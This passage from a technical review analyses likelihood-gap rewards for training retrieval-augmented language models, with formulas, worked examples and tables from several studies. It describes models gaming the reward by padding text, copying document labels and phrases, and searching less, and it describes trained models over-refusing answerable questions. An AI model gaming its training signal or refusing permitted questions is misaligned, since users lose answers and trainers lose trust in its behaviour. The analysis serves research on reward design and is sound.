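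Qian and colleagues also checked the questions with a judge that saw only one shortcut context at a time. Of 100 questions from Dr. Free, between 2 and 5 were answerable from each type of shortcut, compared with 20 to 51 for the difficulty reward. Since the judge didn't use the likelihoods from training, this is good evidence that a likelihood gap can pick out questions that need their documents, provided the comparison includes the shortcuts. Dr. Free's reward is also faster to compute, because the solver doesn't have to attempt each question several times. Fifty updates of the proposer took 0.82 hours instead of 7.88.

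Qian and colleagues normally replace the scoring model with the newest solver after each round. When they kept the original model as the scorer for a second round, the solver's reward on its training questions was higher than with the updated scorer, but its score on held-out questions fell from 0.363 to 0.243. With the updated scorer, the held-out score fell only from 0.378 to 0.373. They attribute this to the proposer having learned to write questions that suited one particular scorer, which became easy without teaching the solver much.

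## How training can raise the gap without better grounding

Training can widen the likelihood gap without grounding the model's answers more firmly in the documents. The model can write more text, assign lower probability to its answers when the documents are missing, copy details that only the documents could supply, or stop making searches that might score badly. Researchers have observed models padding their text and searching less, but the evidence for the other two behaviors is less direct.

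### Longer text

The raw gap of a response is the sum of its tokens' gaps, so any extra token with a positive gap raises it. When Tan and colleagues used this sum without correcting for length, the model quickly learned to write long, highly repetitive responses that reached the generation limit.

A response can raise this reward by repeating itself, even though a fact it has already stated has almost no gap. If each token of a repeated passage is likelier with the documents by just 0.02 nats, 100 such tokens add 2 nats, which is 38% of the total gap of the five-token Copenhagen answer (5.2 nats). Such small differences matter in GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

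Tan and colleagues then tried dividing by the length $T$ and by $\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by $T$ kept the length of responses flat and, they report, seriously slowed learning. With $\sqrt{T}$, responses grew at first and then settled at a stable length. One formula covers all three versions. If the divisor is $T^a$ and the response's total gap is $\mathcal{E}$, an extra token with gap $g$ raises the reward when, approximately,

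$$g > a \, \frac{\mathcal{E}}{T}$$

For the plain sum, $a = 0$, so a new token raises the score if its gap is positive. When the sum is divided by $\sqrt{T}$, the token's gap must exceed half the response's average gap per token, and when it is divided by $T$, the gap must exceed the whole average. Dividing by $T$ gives a model little reason to bring in more evidence, because adding a second fact that is exactly as informative as the first doesn't raise the score.

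This fits the three length curves, but a flat length is not a failure in itself, and Tan and colleagues don't give test scores for the three versions. The case for $\sqrt{T}$ therefore rests mostly on response length. Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ also doesn't reliably prevent padding, since the model that Hsu and colleagues trained with it still padded its answers. Dividing by $T$ risks making the output too short, as happened in *Evidence-RL*, where the reasoning shrank to a few tokens.

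Scoring a reference answer fixes the length of the scored text, but an agent can still exploit the length of its queries. Liang and colleagues add their reward to the tokens of the query. Suppose the processed gap is 2 and the weight is 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.6. If every token gets 0.6, a 5-token query gets 3 in total and a 20-token query gets 12. If the 0.6 is divided among the tokens, both queries get 0.6 in total. Without this division, the agent wrote abnormally long queries, and average exact match fell from 0.430 to 0.408, losing most of the improvement over the 0.403 that the same system scored without any gap reward.

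### Lowering the score without the evidence

Training can also widen the gap by making the answer less likely when the evidence is missing. Whether an update pushes that likelihood down depends on how the gap is used to compute the update.

In GRPO the gap is a reward, which the trainer treats as a fixed number. Leaving out the KL penalty and the limit on the size of updates, the update for a rollout $y$ with advantage $A(y)$ follows

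$$A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid q, E)$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which the weights $\theta$ must move to raise what follows it. The score without the evidence affects only the size and sign of $A(y)$. Nothing in the formula moves the weights so as to lower $\log P_\theta(y \mid q)$. A general fall in these scores wouldn't help the policy either. If all eight rollouts lost 1 nat without the documents, each raw gap would grow by 1 nat, and GRPO would subtract the increase along with the group's mean. The scores can still drift, because the model uses the same weights for both prompts and training on one changes its probabilities after the other.

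The situation is different if the gap is part of the loss and the trainer differentiates through both scores. The update then follows

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid q, E) - \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid q)$$

and its second term directly makes the answer less likely without the evidence. It may also be the stronger of the two. A language model gives each token a raw score before converting the scores to probabilities, and a small change in a token's raw score changes its log-probability at the rate $1 - p$, where $p$ is its current probability. In the invented example, "Copenhagen" has a probability of 0.82 with the documents and 0.014 without them, so the rates are 0.18 and 0.99. The push to lower the second score is more than five times as strong as the push to raise the first, and the imbalance grows as the model gets better at answering from its documents.

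Wang and colleagues used a loss of this kind in PAPO, their method for questions about images. With $r$ for the ratio of a response's probabilities given the full and the partly covered image, so that $\log r$ is the likelihood gap, the added term is

$$\gamma\,(r - \log r - 1)$$

where $\gamma$ is its weight. As printed, the expression in brackets is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows when either one exceeds the other. A gap of 2 nats contributes 4.4 and a gap of −2 contributes 1.1, so a response can earn something even when seeing the whole image makes it less likely.

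At moderate weights, the loss seems to improve how the model uses the image. Wang and colleagues examined 200 errors of a model trained with ordinary GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. PAPO reduced errors of this type by 30.5%. At higher weights, training collapsed. A weight of 0.02 was safe for the 3-billion-parameter model but not for the 7-billion-parameter one, and covering the entire image made training collapse sooner.

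One early sign of the collapse was that updates for a growing share of tokens hit the algorithm's size limit. The reward for correct answers then fell, the model's output distributions became more spread out with both the full and the covered image, and the PAPO term, which the loss was meant to increase, dropped sharply.

Wang and colleagues tried four remedies on the 7B model with a weight of 0.02. Two penalize entropy on one version of the image, and a third penalizes it on both. Penalizing entropy keeps a distribution from spreading out.

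| Remedy | Effect on collapse | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | prevented | 60.4 |
| Entropy penalty, full image | prevented | 61.1 |
| Entropy penalty, covered image | delayed | – |
| Entropy penalty, both | prevented | 61.7 |

Ordinary GRPO scored 58.8%. No remedy saved the runs with a weight of 0.04.

The table also suggests that a fall in the second score wasn't the main cause of the collapse. Wang and colleagues estimate entropy from the log-probability of the response itself, so the penalty on the covered image directly opposes such a fall. If the fall had been the main cause, this penalty should have worked well, but it only delayed the collapse. PAPO shows that a loss differentiated through both scores can be unstable, but not that the model suppressed its answers without the evidence. A run that held the second score fixed during each update would test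 for suppression more directly.

### The rising perplexity in CTRL-RAG

Tan and colleagues tracked their two scores separately. They plot what they call perplexity, defined as $\exp(-S)$, where $S$ is the summed log-likelihood of the response. This perplexity dropped early in training and then levelled off when the prompt contained all the documents, but rose steadily when the prompt lacked the most important supporting document. They conclude that the model was relying less on its own knowledge and learning to answer strictly from the documents.

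That is one possible reading. Another is suppression, meaning that the model became less likely to give the same answers without the document. The third is that the gap grew because the responses themselves changed, since the trainer scores new text at every step and the responses were getting longer.

Perplexity normally uses the average log-likelihood per token, which removes most of the effect of length. This version uses the total. For the five-token Copenhagen answer, with log-likelihoods of −1.2 with the documents and −6.4 without them, it gives 3.3 and 602. If the 20-token version of the answer scores −5.0 and −11.0, the values are 148 and about 60,000. The value without the documents is about 100 times higher for the longer answer, although the ordinary perplexity per token without the documents falls from 3.6 to 1.7.

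However, extra length of any kind would tend to raise both figures, and in CTRL-RAG the figure with the documents fell and then held steady. So either the added text was easy to predict with the documents and hard to predict without them, as copied text would be, or the model became more certain of its wording in general, which offset the extra length. Length also can't explain a rise that continued after the responses stopped growing, but a larger share of copied text could.

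The best evidence against suppression is the model's stable accuracy without documents, but accuracy can stay the same while the probability of a correct answer falls. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will usually still give the answer. The accuracy test also removed every document, while the perplexity came from prompts that still contained the noisy documents and any other supporting ones. A model could learn not to answer from memory when its documents lack the answer, yet still do so when it has no documents, which is the behavior many users would want.

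The gap was a fixed reward in these runs, so training didn't directly lower the score without the supporting document. The change in the text the model wrote seems the most likely main cause of the rise in perplexity. To check, one could take responses written before training and compute their per-token scores at every checkpoint, with and without the document. If the score without the document fell, the model would have become less likely to give those responses without it. If that score stayed flat, the rise in perplexity would have come from the change in what the model wrote.

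Liang and colleagues offer a different argument that their gap grew for good reasons. The average gap of the first search in a rollout rose from about 0.45 to 0.92 nats per token, and that of the second rose from near zero to 0.32. They argue that the curves for different searches would have converged if the policy were inflating the gap uniformly, and they did not. But adding the same amount to every curve would leave them parallel, so this doesn't rule out uniform inflation. The difference between the average gaps of rollouts that ended in correct and incorrect answers is better evidence. It widened during training, and a uniform fall in the scores with random documents would have left it unchanged.

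### Frozen scorers

In their work on sign language, Rao and colleagues guard against suppression by using a frozen copy of the model to compute the score without retrieved sentences. Their fine-tuning leaves out these sentences half of the time, so the frozen copy has already been trained on prompts without them, and a low score is less likely to come from an unusual prompt.

The score with retrieval still comes from the policy, which creates a new problem. Write $P_\theta$ for the policy and $P_0$ for the frozen copy. Ignoring the division by length, the reward splits into

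$$\underbrace{\log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid q, E)}{P_0(y \mid q, E)}}_{\text{change since the start}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P_0(y \mid q, E)}{P_0(y \mid q)}}_{\text{gap for the frozen model}}$$

Only the second part compares a prompt with evidence to one without. The first part measures how much likelier the translation has become since reinforcement learning began. A translation that gained probability in earlier updates therefore gets a higher reward in later ones, even if the retrieved sentences did not cause the increase. The average of the first part over the policy's outputs is the policy's KL divergence from the frozen model, which the KL penalty in the same training run is meant to limit.

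Rao and colleagues don't report that this caused trouble, and their reward for translation quality would work against it. They don't compare the frozen scorer with a live one, so it is unclear whether a live scorer would have led to suppression. Since GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number, the danger was probably smaller than in a method like PAPO.

Hsu and colleagues took both scores from the frozen copy, which removes the first part of the sum and rules out suppression. This doesn't prevent copying or the padding that their policy learned to write.

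### Document numbers and copied phrases

Tan and colleagues show the gap of each token in a sample response. Document numbers and copied details such as "1st, 1895" have large gaps. They present this as evidence that the reward teaches the model to locate and use its sources, but the reward could also teach the model to mention them.

When the trainer deletes document 11, its label disappears too. Suppose the model gives the number "11" a probability of 0.60 when the document is in the prompt and 0.01 when it isn't. The gap is 4.1 nats, as large as the gap for the word "Copenhagen" in the earlier example. A model that remembers Utzon's birthplace could write "Document 11 confirms that Utzon was born in Copenhagen" and get a large reward for the number alone. As with a citation reward, the model would have to match Utzon's name to the right document but wouldn't need that document to answer.

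Copying phrases from the evidence can also raise the gap. Multiplying the reward by correctness doesn't prevent this, since adding copied text to a correct answer doesn't make it wrong.

The token scores show a reward for such text in at least one response, but they don't show that training made the model copy more. Testing that would require counting the document numbers and the long word sequences shared with the documents in the model's answers before and after training, then comparing the change with that of a model trained only for accuracy.

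Rao and colleagues show how easily a model learns to copy, although their training didn't involve a gap reward. During fine-tuning, their system retrieves translations of similar clips from the training data, and some of those clips have exactly the same translation as the current one. Unless these were filtered out, the correct answer was often in the prompt, and the model could repeat it. On the test set, where that shortcut was almost never available, the model trained without the filter scored 11.2 BLEU-4, compared with 31.2 for the model trained with it. A gap reward would favour the same shortcut, because a line copied from the prompt has a large gap.

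Several changes might help. They require little extra computation, but each needs a test. The trainer could replace the text of document 11 but keep its label, so that the number appears in both prompts. It could also leave document numbers out of the sum. A third option is to score only the final answer, but the answer has almost no gap if the visible reasoning has already stated it.

If the trainer scores the reference answer instead, copying into the response doesn't directly affect the score. An agent can still raise the score by writing likely answers into its reasoning, so ECA leaves the agent's words out of the prompt.

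### Fewer searches

A search gets a negative gap when its results make the correct answer less likely than random documents do. Because an agent can avoid this penalty by searching less as well as by searching better, Liang and colleagues reduce negative gaps to a tenth of their size. They also tested the full penalty.

The two runs searched equally often for about 30 training steps. The normal run then settled at about 1.85 searches per rollout, while searches in the run with full penalties fell steadily towards 1.0. The full-penalty run's average exact match was 0.391, lower than the 0.403 of the system with no gap reward. An agent that searches less has to rely more on memory, so this is the clearest case in these experiments of a gap reward causing the opposite of what its designers wanted.

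The curve approaches one search per rollout, although Liang and colleagues describe the agent as learning not to search at all. Early in training, the average gap was clearly positive for first searches, near zero for second searches, and lower still for third searches. Full penalties would therefore have discouraged mainly the follow-up searches, which may explain why the agent kept searching once. For the Opera House question, an agent that stops after one search may learn that Utzon was the architect and then have to recall or guess his birthplace.

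That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by about 3 points on each of the three single-hop datasets, where one search is usually enough. Liang and colleagues point out that occasional large penalties can dominate a batch of updates, and this could reduce accuracy on all kinds of questions. The penalties also didn't fade as the agent improved. In the normal run, about 27% of searches still had a gap below −0.5 at the end of training.

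Removing all negative gaps worked less well than keeping a tenth of them, presumably because the agent then isn't penalized for bad queries. TIPS handles the problem differently, by making its rewards add up to the same total however often the agent searches.

Avoidance also makes the average gap a less reliable measure of progress. If an agent stops making the searches that tend to score badly, its average gap per search rises even if the remaining searches are no better. The average gap is easier to interpret when plotted next to the number of searches.

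### Rewards from confidence alone

Other researchers have rewarded models for their confidence without comparing two contexts. Some rewarded self-certainty, which is high when the model's next-token probabilities are far from uniform, and others rewarded low entropy. These rewards don't require known correct answers, but their failures suggest that any reward a model computes from its own probabilities could fail in similar ways.

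*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) derives the policies that such rewards favour and finds that they amplify what the model already considers likely. The simplest case uses the log-probability of an output under the starting model $P_0$ as the reward. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$P(y) \propto P_0(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, training with $\beta = 0.5$ changes them to 0.77 and 0.23, whether or not the first answer is correct.

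Confidence is useful only while it correlates with correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that the starting model must also already give good solutions a useful amount of probability. The correlation can break down as training continues, and the survey lists overconfidence, missing transition words and worse reasoning among the results of minimizing entropy.

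*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports such a collapse on programming problems. Self-certainty rose steeply while performance declined. With 16 rollouts per problem, self-certainty rose fastest and the collapse was more severe. Performance ended at a similarly poor level regardless of the number of rollouts, so exploring more outputs didn't help. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

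*Know When to Explore* (2025), which combines certainty with a check of the answer, also found that models exploited the certainty signal. It therefore rescales certainty to a range from 0 to 1 within each group of responses, so that extreme log-probabilities can't dominate. Tan and colleagues rescale the gap in the same way in their hybrid reward. Rescaling limits the size of the reward but doesn't change how the responses rank, so the most extreme response in the group still gets the highest score.

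Unlike these rewards, the likelihood gap doesn't reward general overconfidence, as long as both scores come from the same model. If the model is equally confident in an answer with and without the documents, the gap is zero. Tan and colleagues trained with the gap reward alone and raised accuracy on all seven tests. But the gap rewards any confidence that depends on the prompt, whatever part of the prompt causes it. When Guo and colleagues trained on the gap alone, their agents relied more on both useful and irrelevant search results.

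### Conflicting evidence on the KL penalty

In trial runs by Tan and colleagues, a KL penalty seemed to cause collapse, which it is usually meant to prevent. Training was stable only without the penalty. They tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and every run collapsed within 20 steps, with falling rewards, garbled text or repetition.

| Experiment | KL coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
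| Tan and colleagues | 0 | stable |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.05 | collapse within 20 steps |
| Liang and colleagues | 0.001 | stable |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.001 | stable |
| *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* | 0.005 | slower decline |
| Wang and colleagues | raised above the default | collapse prevented |

Tan and colleagues explain that their reward encourages the model to make its responses more likely, while the KL penalty discourages any departure from the original model's probabilities. But almost every reward conflicts with a KL penalty, because learning anything changes those probabilities. Such a conflict would probably slow learning, but it doesn't clearly explain why a penalty that keeps the model close to the original, which writes fluent text, would produce garbled text.

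The size of the coefficient may matter, since the smallest one they tried is ten times the value used in the two search-agent experiments. But those experiments also differ in other ways. Liang and colleagues score the reference answer, and both groups combine the gap with a reward for the final answer.

The penalty's formula suggests another possible explanation. Tan and colleagues write it as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. If a trainer differentiates this expression directly on sampled text, the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ term drops out because it doesn't depend on the policy's weights. The remaining gradient, $\beta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, averages to zero over the policy's own outputs, so the penalty would add noise to the updates without pulling the policy back toward the original model. The formula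 may only be shorthand for the usual GRPO penalty, in which case this explanation fails.

Running CTRL-RAG with a standard KL penalty and a coefficient of 0.001 would help distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does, CTRL-RAG's collapse is only weak evidence that likelihood-gap rewards and KL penalties are incompatible, especially since a stronger penalty stabilized PAPO.

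## When a large gap goes with a wrong or unsupported answer

A bad answer can have a large likelihood gap even if the model hasn't learned to exploit the reward. The documents may be wrong or omit a fact the answer needs.

### False documents

Suppose Utzon's biography wrongly gives his birthplace as Aalborg, and the model half-remembers the right answer. With invented probabilities for one-token answers, the gaps are:

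| Answer | With the false biography | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aalborg | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| Copenhagen | 0.15 | 0.60 | −1.39 |

The wrong answer has the large gap because it follows the document. Tan and colleagues call answers like "Aalborg" "faithfully wrong". They also concede that their reward can penalize a correct answer recalled from memory when it contradicts a false document.

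Their hybrid reward addresses the first error by multiplying the gap score by correctness. "Aalborg" then gets a reward of zero because it is wrong, but "Copenhagen" also gets zero because its gap is below the threshold. If every rollout gives one of these two answers, the policy learns nothing from the question. Adding correctness to the gap score with equal weight doesn't help either, since "Aalborg" gets 1 + 0 and "Copenhagen" gets 0 + 1, which are equal. A plain accuracy reward would favour "Copenhagen".

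The correctness check also needs reference answers. A company that trains a model on its own manuals may have none, and some of its manuals will be out of date. The gap would be most useful there because it doesn't need reference answers, but without them the company can't run the correctness check. HotpotQA and MuSiQue have reference answers, but those answers come from the supporting passages, so the check would rarely need to catch an answer based on a false document.

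The harm a false document does also depends on the comparison context. In CTRL-RAG, a false document without a "supporting" label stays in both prompts, so copying from it earns little reward. CIPO hides all the latest search results from the comparison context, so a false result counts as much as a true one.

### Tests that count the false answer as correct

PRGB can't reveal too much trust in documents, because it counts the value in the relevant document as the right answer by definition.

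Other work on faithfulness makes the same choice. *Context-DPO* (2024) introduced ConFiQA, a set of questions whose documents contradict real facts, which counts the document's answer as correct and the real answer as a failure to update. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides training data in which the altered answer is the target. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses a likelihood comparison to select false documents for training, preferring those that make the false answer much more predictable than the question alone does.

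*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) also uses ConFiQA but counts the real answer as correct, so the same response to the same prompt can be scored as faithful in one paper and wrong in another.

Untrained models already often follow false documents. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the questions in NQ-Swap correctly without documents and 42.0% with misleading ones. The prompt included instructions to put the correct answer first and treat the documents with scepticism.

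*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what faithfulness training adds. It used GRPO to train four models to answer when the documents contain the answer and to decline when they don't. None of the training documents were deliberately false. The next table shows how the models responded to ConFiQA's false documents before and after training. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

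| Model | Gives the false answer | Declines | Gives another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 → 47.0 | 18.5 → 19.2 | 52.0 → 33.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.2 → 46.4 | 37.4 → 24.4 | 44.4 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9 → 40.7 | 22.1 → 28.1 | 41.0 → 31.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.2 → 41.7 | 9.0 → 21.0 | 50.8 → 37.3 |

The last column includes any true answers from memory, so the highest possible rate of true answers fell by 10 to 18 points. The actual rate is unknown because that column also includes other mistakes. The prompt told the models to use only the documents, so they were following instructions. But a user who wanted the truth would have been worse off with the two Llama models, which repeated the false answer far more often.

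*FAITH* (2026) describes individual cases of the same failure. It trains a model to revise another model's answers using retrieved passages, and sometimes a misleading passage caused the trained model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Training models to resist false documents

*Resisting Contextual Interference* describes Knowledgeable-R1, a method that trains models to do the reverse. The model answers each question both with and without documents. The trainer takes the answer written without documents, scores it by teacher forcing in the prompt that includes them, and makes it more likely there if it is correct. In the example above, this would raise the 0.15 for "Copenhagen" and bring its negative gap closer to zero. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, because otherwise the model would learn to rely on documents almost every time.

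The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on three parts of ConFiQA. Both trained versions saw correct and wrong documents in equal numbers.

| Version | Correct documents | Wrong documents |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, no training | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Documents, no training | 68.8 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with an accuracy reward | 78.3 | 24.2 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 |

Training with the accuracy reward alone more than doubled accuracy when the documents were wrong, because the model got no reward for following a false document. Knowledgeable-R1 added another 13 points. On the questions that the untrained model could answer without documents, accuracy with wrong documents was 27% before training, 56% with the accuracy reward alone and 78% with Knowledgeable-R1.

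When the documents were correct, this resistance lowered accuracy by about one point, or about two with Llama-3.1-8B. When the documents contradicted each other, the two trained versions had similar accuracy. Knowledgeable-R1 was one point higher with Qwen and three points lower with Llama.

*Parameters vs. Context* (2026) has the same aim but fine-tunes the model on transcripts of debates between models. It reports that the fine-tuned model resists misleading documents better and gives fewer incomplete answers.

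None of these experiments used a likelihood gap as the reward. No published test seems to give a gap-trained model false documents and score its answers against the truth. The results from the accuracy-trained models suggest that such a test should vary the training documents as well as the reward, because training without false documents doesn't reward a model for doubting a document.

### What the gap does with a refusal

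If the search finds document 3 but misses Utzon's biography, the best response is to decline, perhaps after naming the architect. Suppose the model's answer is "I don't know". In this invented example, the comparison context has only noisy documents:

| Supporting documents in the prompt | Probability with them | Without them | Gap of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −3.40 |
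| 3 only | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| none | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Evidence usually makes a refusal less likely, so a refusal's gap is usually negative or zero. That penalty is appropriate in the first row, where the model should have answered. In the other two rows, the refusal is correct but gets no reward. In the second row, a guess such as "Utzon was born in Aarhus" can score higher than the refusal, because document 3 makes the name Utzon more likely.

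A fuller refusal ("The architect was Utzon, but the documents don't give his birthplace") would get the same credit for the name. In both cases the reward comes from the copied fact and hardly depends on whether the answer guesses or declines.

A trainer could store "I don't know" as the reference answer for such questions, but this has the same problem as "Copenhagen" above. Multiplying the gap by correctness still gives the refusal a score of zero, and adding correctness to the gap can give it the same score as a guess.

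In designs that score a stored reference answer, a refusal doesn't affect the score because the agent's final answer isn't scored. If the refusal itself is scored and the comparison context has no documents, its gap may even become positive. This could happen when a model answers from memory given only the question but declines given twenty unhelpful documents.

A trainer who has the missing document could reverse the comparison by adding that document for the second score. With the figures in the table, "I don't know" would score $\log(0.50/0.02) = 3.2$ when document 11 is missing. A refusal would get a high reward only if adding the missing document made it much less likely. This would need pairs of prompts with and without the crucial document, like those Zhang and colleagues built.

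### Answering without enough evidence

Zhang and colleagues asked models each question twice, once with documents that contain the answer and once after replacing a supporting passage or rewriting the text to remove the key information. They tested 39 models on 3,344 of these paired versions. Thirty-five of the models were clearly more likely to answer without enough evidence than to decline with enough. Llama-3.3-70B answered 33% of the questions it should have declined and declined 8% of those it should have answered.

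Written reasoning often made this worse. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of the unanswerable questions when it responded directly and 57% when it reasoned first. Some of these answers were correct, which suggests the models were drawing on memory.

Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct refusal, and −1 for a refusal when the documents were sufficient or for any answer when they weren't. The mix of training questions had a large effect, and a roughly equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions worked best. When every training question was answerable, both Llama models learned to answer every unanswerable question too. When none was answerable, the models declined so often that almost no pair had both a correct answer and a correct refusal.

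The source of the training questions also mattered. In one run, all the answerable training questions were multi-hop and all the unanswerable ones needed a single fact. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 63% of the unanswerable multi-hop questions and declined 62% of the answerable single-fact ones. It had apparently learned to recognize the type of question. When each training question was paired with both context that answered it and context that didn't, those rates fell to 18% and 8%.

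These results raise the concern that models trained on CTRL-RAG may have become more willing to guess. Its reward requires at least one supporting document to delete, so it can't use prompts that have none, and its tests measure accuracy. The effect would be weaker than in the all-answerable runs, though, because CTRL-RAG has no explicit penalty for refusing.

### Rewards for declining

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reward the decision to decline separately from the answer. For half of their training questions, they remove the supporting passages from the search results and put distracting ones in their place. The model must either quote its evidence or state that the evidence is insufficient, and a program scores the output in stages:

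- A correctly formatted output earns 0.5. Any other output earns 0.
- The right choice between quoting evidence and declaring it insufficient earns another 1. After the wrong choice, scoring stops.
- If the documents are sufficient, the model earns more for quoting the annotated evidence and giving the reference answer.

A correct refusal thus earns 1.5. The model may add a guess from memory after a warning, but the guess earns nothing.

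The next table compares this method with two earlier ones on Qwen3-4B. ARENA is the design by Ren and colleagues that rewards a list of useful passages, and TrustAlign trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The figures are the percentages of responses that another model judged correct. QASPER asks questions about research papers.

| Training | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable |
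|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 60.8 | 78.8 | 42.2 |
| ARENA | 90.5 | 38.7 | 73.5 | 20.7 |
| TrustAlign | 11.5 | 96.6 | 36.8 | 61.0 |
| GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 74.9 |

GRACE has the best balance, gaining 33 points on unanswerable questions in QASPER and losing 5 on answerable ones. ARENA's reward doesn't account for missing evidence, and the ARENA-trained model declined to answer less often than the untrained one.

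GRACE had the opposite effect on Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. Correct refusals fell from 89% to 45%, while correct answers rose from 27% to 89%. This was an improvement overall because the untrained model had declined nearly every question, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did slightly better (72.4% of all responses correct, against 70.8% for GRACE). Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once.

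Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with PPO on multi-hop questions. Some prompts had only the right documents, some also had distractors, and some had only distractors, in which case the correct response was to decline. Besides rewarding correctness, they used a ranking model to score how relevant the model's reasoning was to the question, and rewarded that score minus the relevance of the best single document. The idea is that reasoning that joins several documents should be more relevant than any one of them.

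The table gives averages over four datasets, in percent.

| Training | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals, right documents only | Wrong refusals, distractors added | Accuracy, right documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 9.9 | 17.0 | 43.1 |
| Without the relevance reward | 94.6 | 35.9 | 46.9 | 48.5 |
| Full reward | 90.3 | 28.2 | 36.3 | 54.4 |

The full reward raised correct refusals by 28 points but nearly tripled wrong refusals when the model had only the right documents. On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, the trained model declined 55% of questions when it had the right documents and 86% when distractors were present. Rajapakse and de Rijke regard the extra caution as a deliberate trade-off for fields such as medicine, but a system that declines most answerable questions would be of little use even there.

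The relevance reward reduced the over-refusal but didn't eliminate it. It also doesn't check for support, since reasoning that places Utzon's birth in Aarhus is about as relevant to the question as reasoning that places it in Copenhagen. Part of the accuracy gain may come from better formatting, because an answer counted only if it appeared inside the required tags.

### Checking support directly

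A grader can also compare the answer with the documents and ignore the model's probabilities. The table shows roughly how two such graders would treat five responses to the Opera House question. The overlap column assumes GRACE's reward.

| Response | Likelihood gap | Entailment | Overlap with annotated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, from the documents | high | high | high |
| Right answer, from memory | low | high | high, if the model adds a matching quotation |
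| Right answer plus an unsupported sentence | high | lower | high |
| Answer copied from a false document | high | high | high for the quotation, low for the answer |
| Correct refusal | about zero | low | high for the decision |

Only the gap scores the first two rows differently, though not for well-known facts, where it is small in both.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, give a formula for an entailment reward. They use it to choose among partial answers during generation, but it could serve in training. A classifier reads a piece of evidence $e$ and a sentence $u$ of the answer, then estimates the probabilities that $e$ implies $u$, is neutral or contradicts it. With $s(e, u)$ for a weighted sum of these three probabilities, the reward for an answer of $L$ sentences is

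$$R = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \max_{e} \, s(e, u_l)$$

An unsupported sentence about weddings lowers this average but leaves the raw gap unchanged. The formula would also give a low score to "Utzon was born in Newcastle", since the page about Arup doesn't imply it. But each sentence has to follow from a single piece of evidence. "The architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in Copenhagen" follows from neither document 3 nor document 11 alone, so it would score badly unless the model split it into two sentences.

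The maximum also weakens the penalty for contradiction, which Xu and colleagues set very high. If the biography contradicts a sentence and a page about Peruvian railways is neutral, the formula uses the neutral score. A contradicted sentence therefore scores no lower than an unsupported one whenever an irrelevant passage is present, as it nearly always is in RAG.

A policy could also raise the average by copying easy sentences from the documents. An answer with one supported and one unsupported sentence averages about 50%, and adding eight copied sentences would raise the average to about 90%.

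The compute required depends on the number of comparisons. Comparing five sentences with twenty passages takes 100 runs of the classifier, which is much smaller than the policy. The method doesn't need reference answers or labels for the supporting documents.

A grader that looks only for contradictions is much weaker. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured faithfulness with such a grader and got scores of 0.89 to 0.90 for answers written with retrieved documents. Answers written without documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict.

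GRACE's overlap score compares the model's quotation with the evidence sentences that annotators marked, using the longest sequence of words they share. It takes almost no compute and, unlike the citation reward described earlier, penalizes a model that quotes everything. It can detect when a response cites the wrong passage, even if that passage strongly influenced the answer. But quoting valid evidence that the annotators didn't mark lowers the score. The score also requires sentence-level labels, which few datasets have, and Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation.

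### StepGap, a hybrid checker

Each step of a multi-hop answer needs to be checked, and *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of model to do this. A language model first checks whether a step is about the right person or thing, whether any refusal is justified, and whether the evidence contains a relevant quotation. An entailment classifier then tests whether the quotation or evidence from earlier searches supports the step's claim. The checker labels a faulty step as a contradicted claim, irrelevant evidence or a missing link. For the Opera House question, it could mark a birthplace as unsupported when the agent has found only document 3. Unlike a plain entailment score, it could also accept a justified refusal.

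StepGap's accuracy is modest. On 181 steps that people had labelled, its F1 for finding faulty steps was 72.0. A version that used only a language model scored 70.1, a published checker called MiniCheck scored 67.3, and the entailment classifier alone scored 61.7. But 59% of the steps were faulty, so a checker that flagged every step would score about 74.

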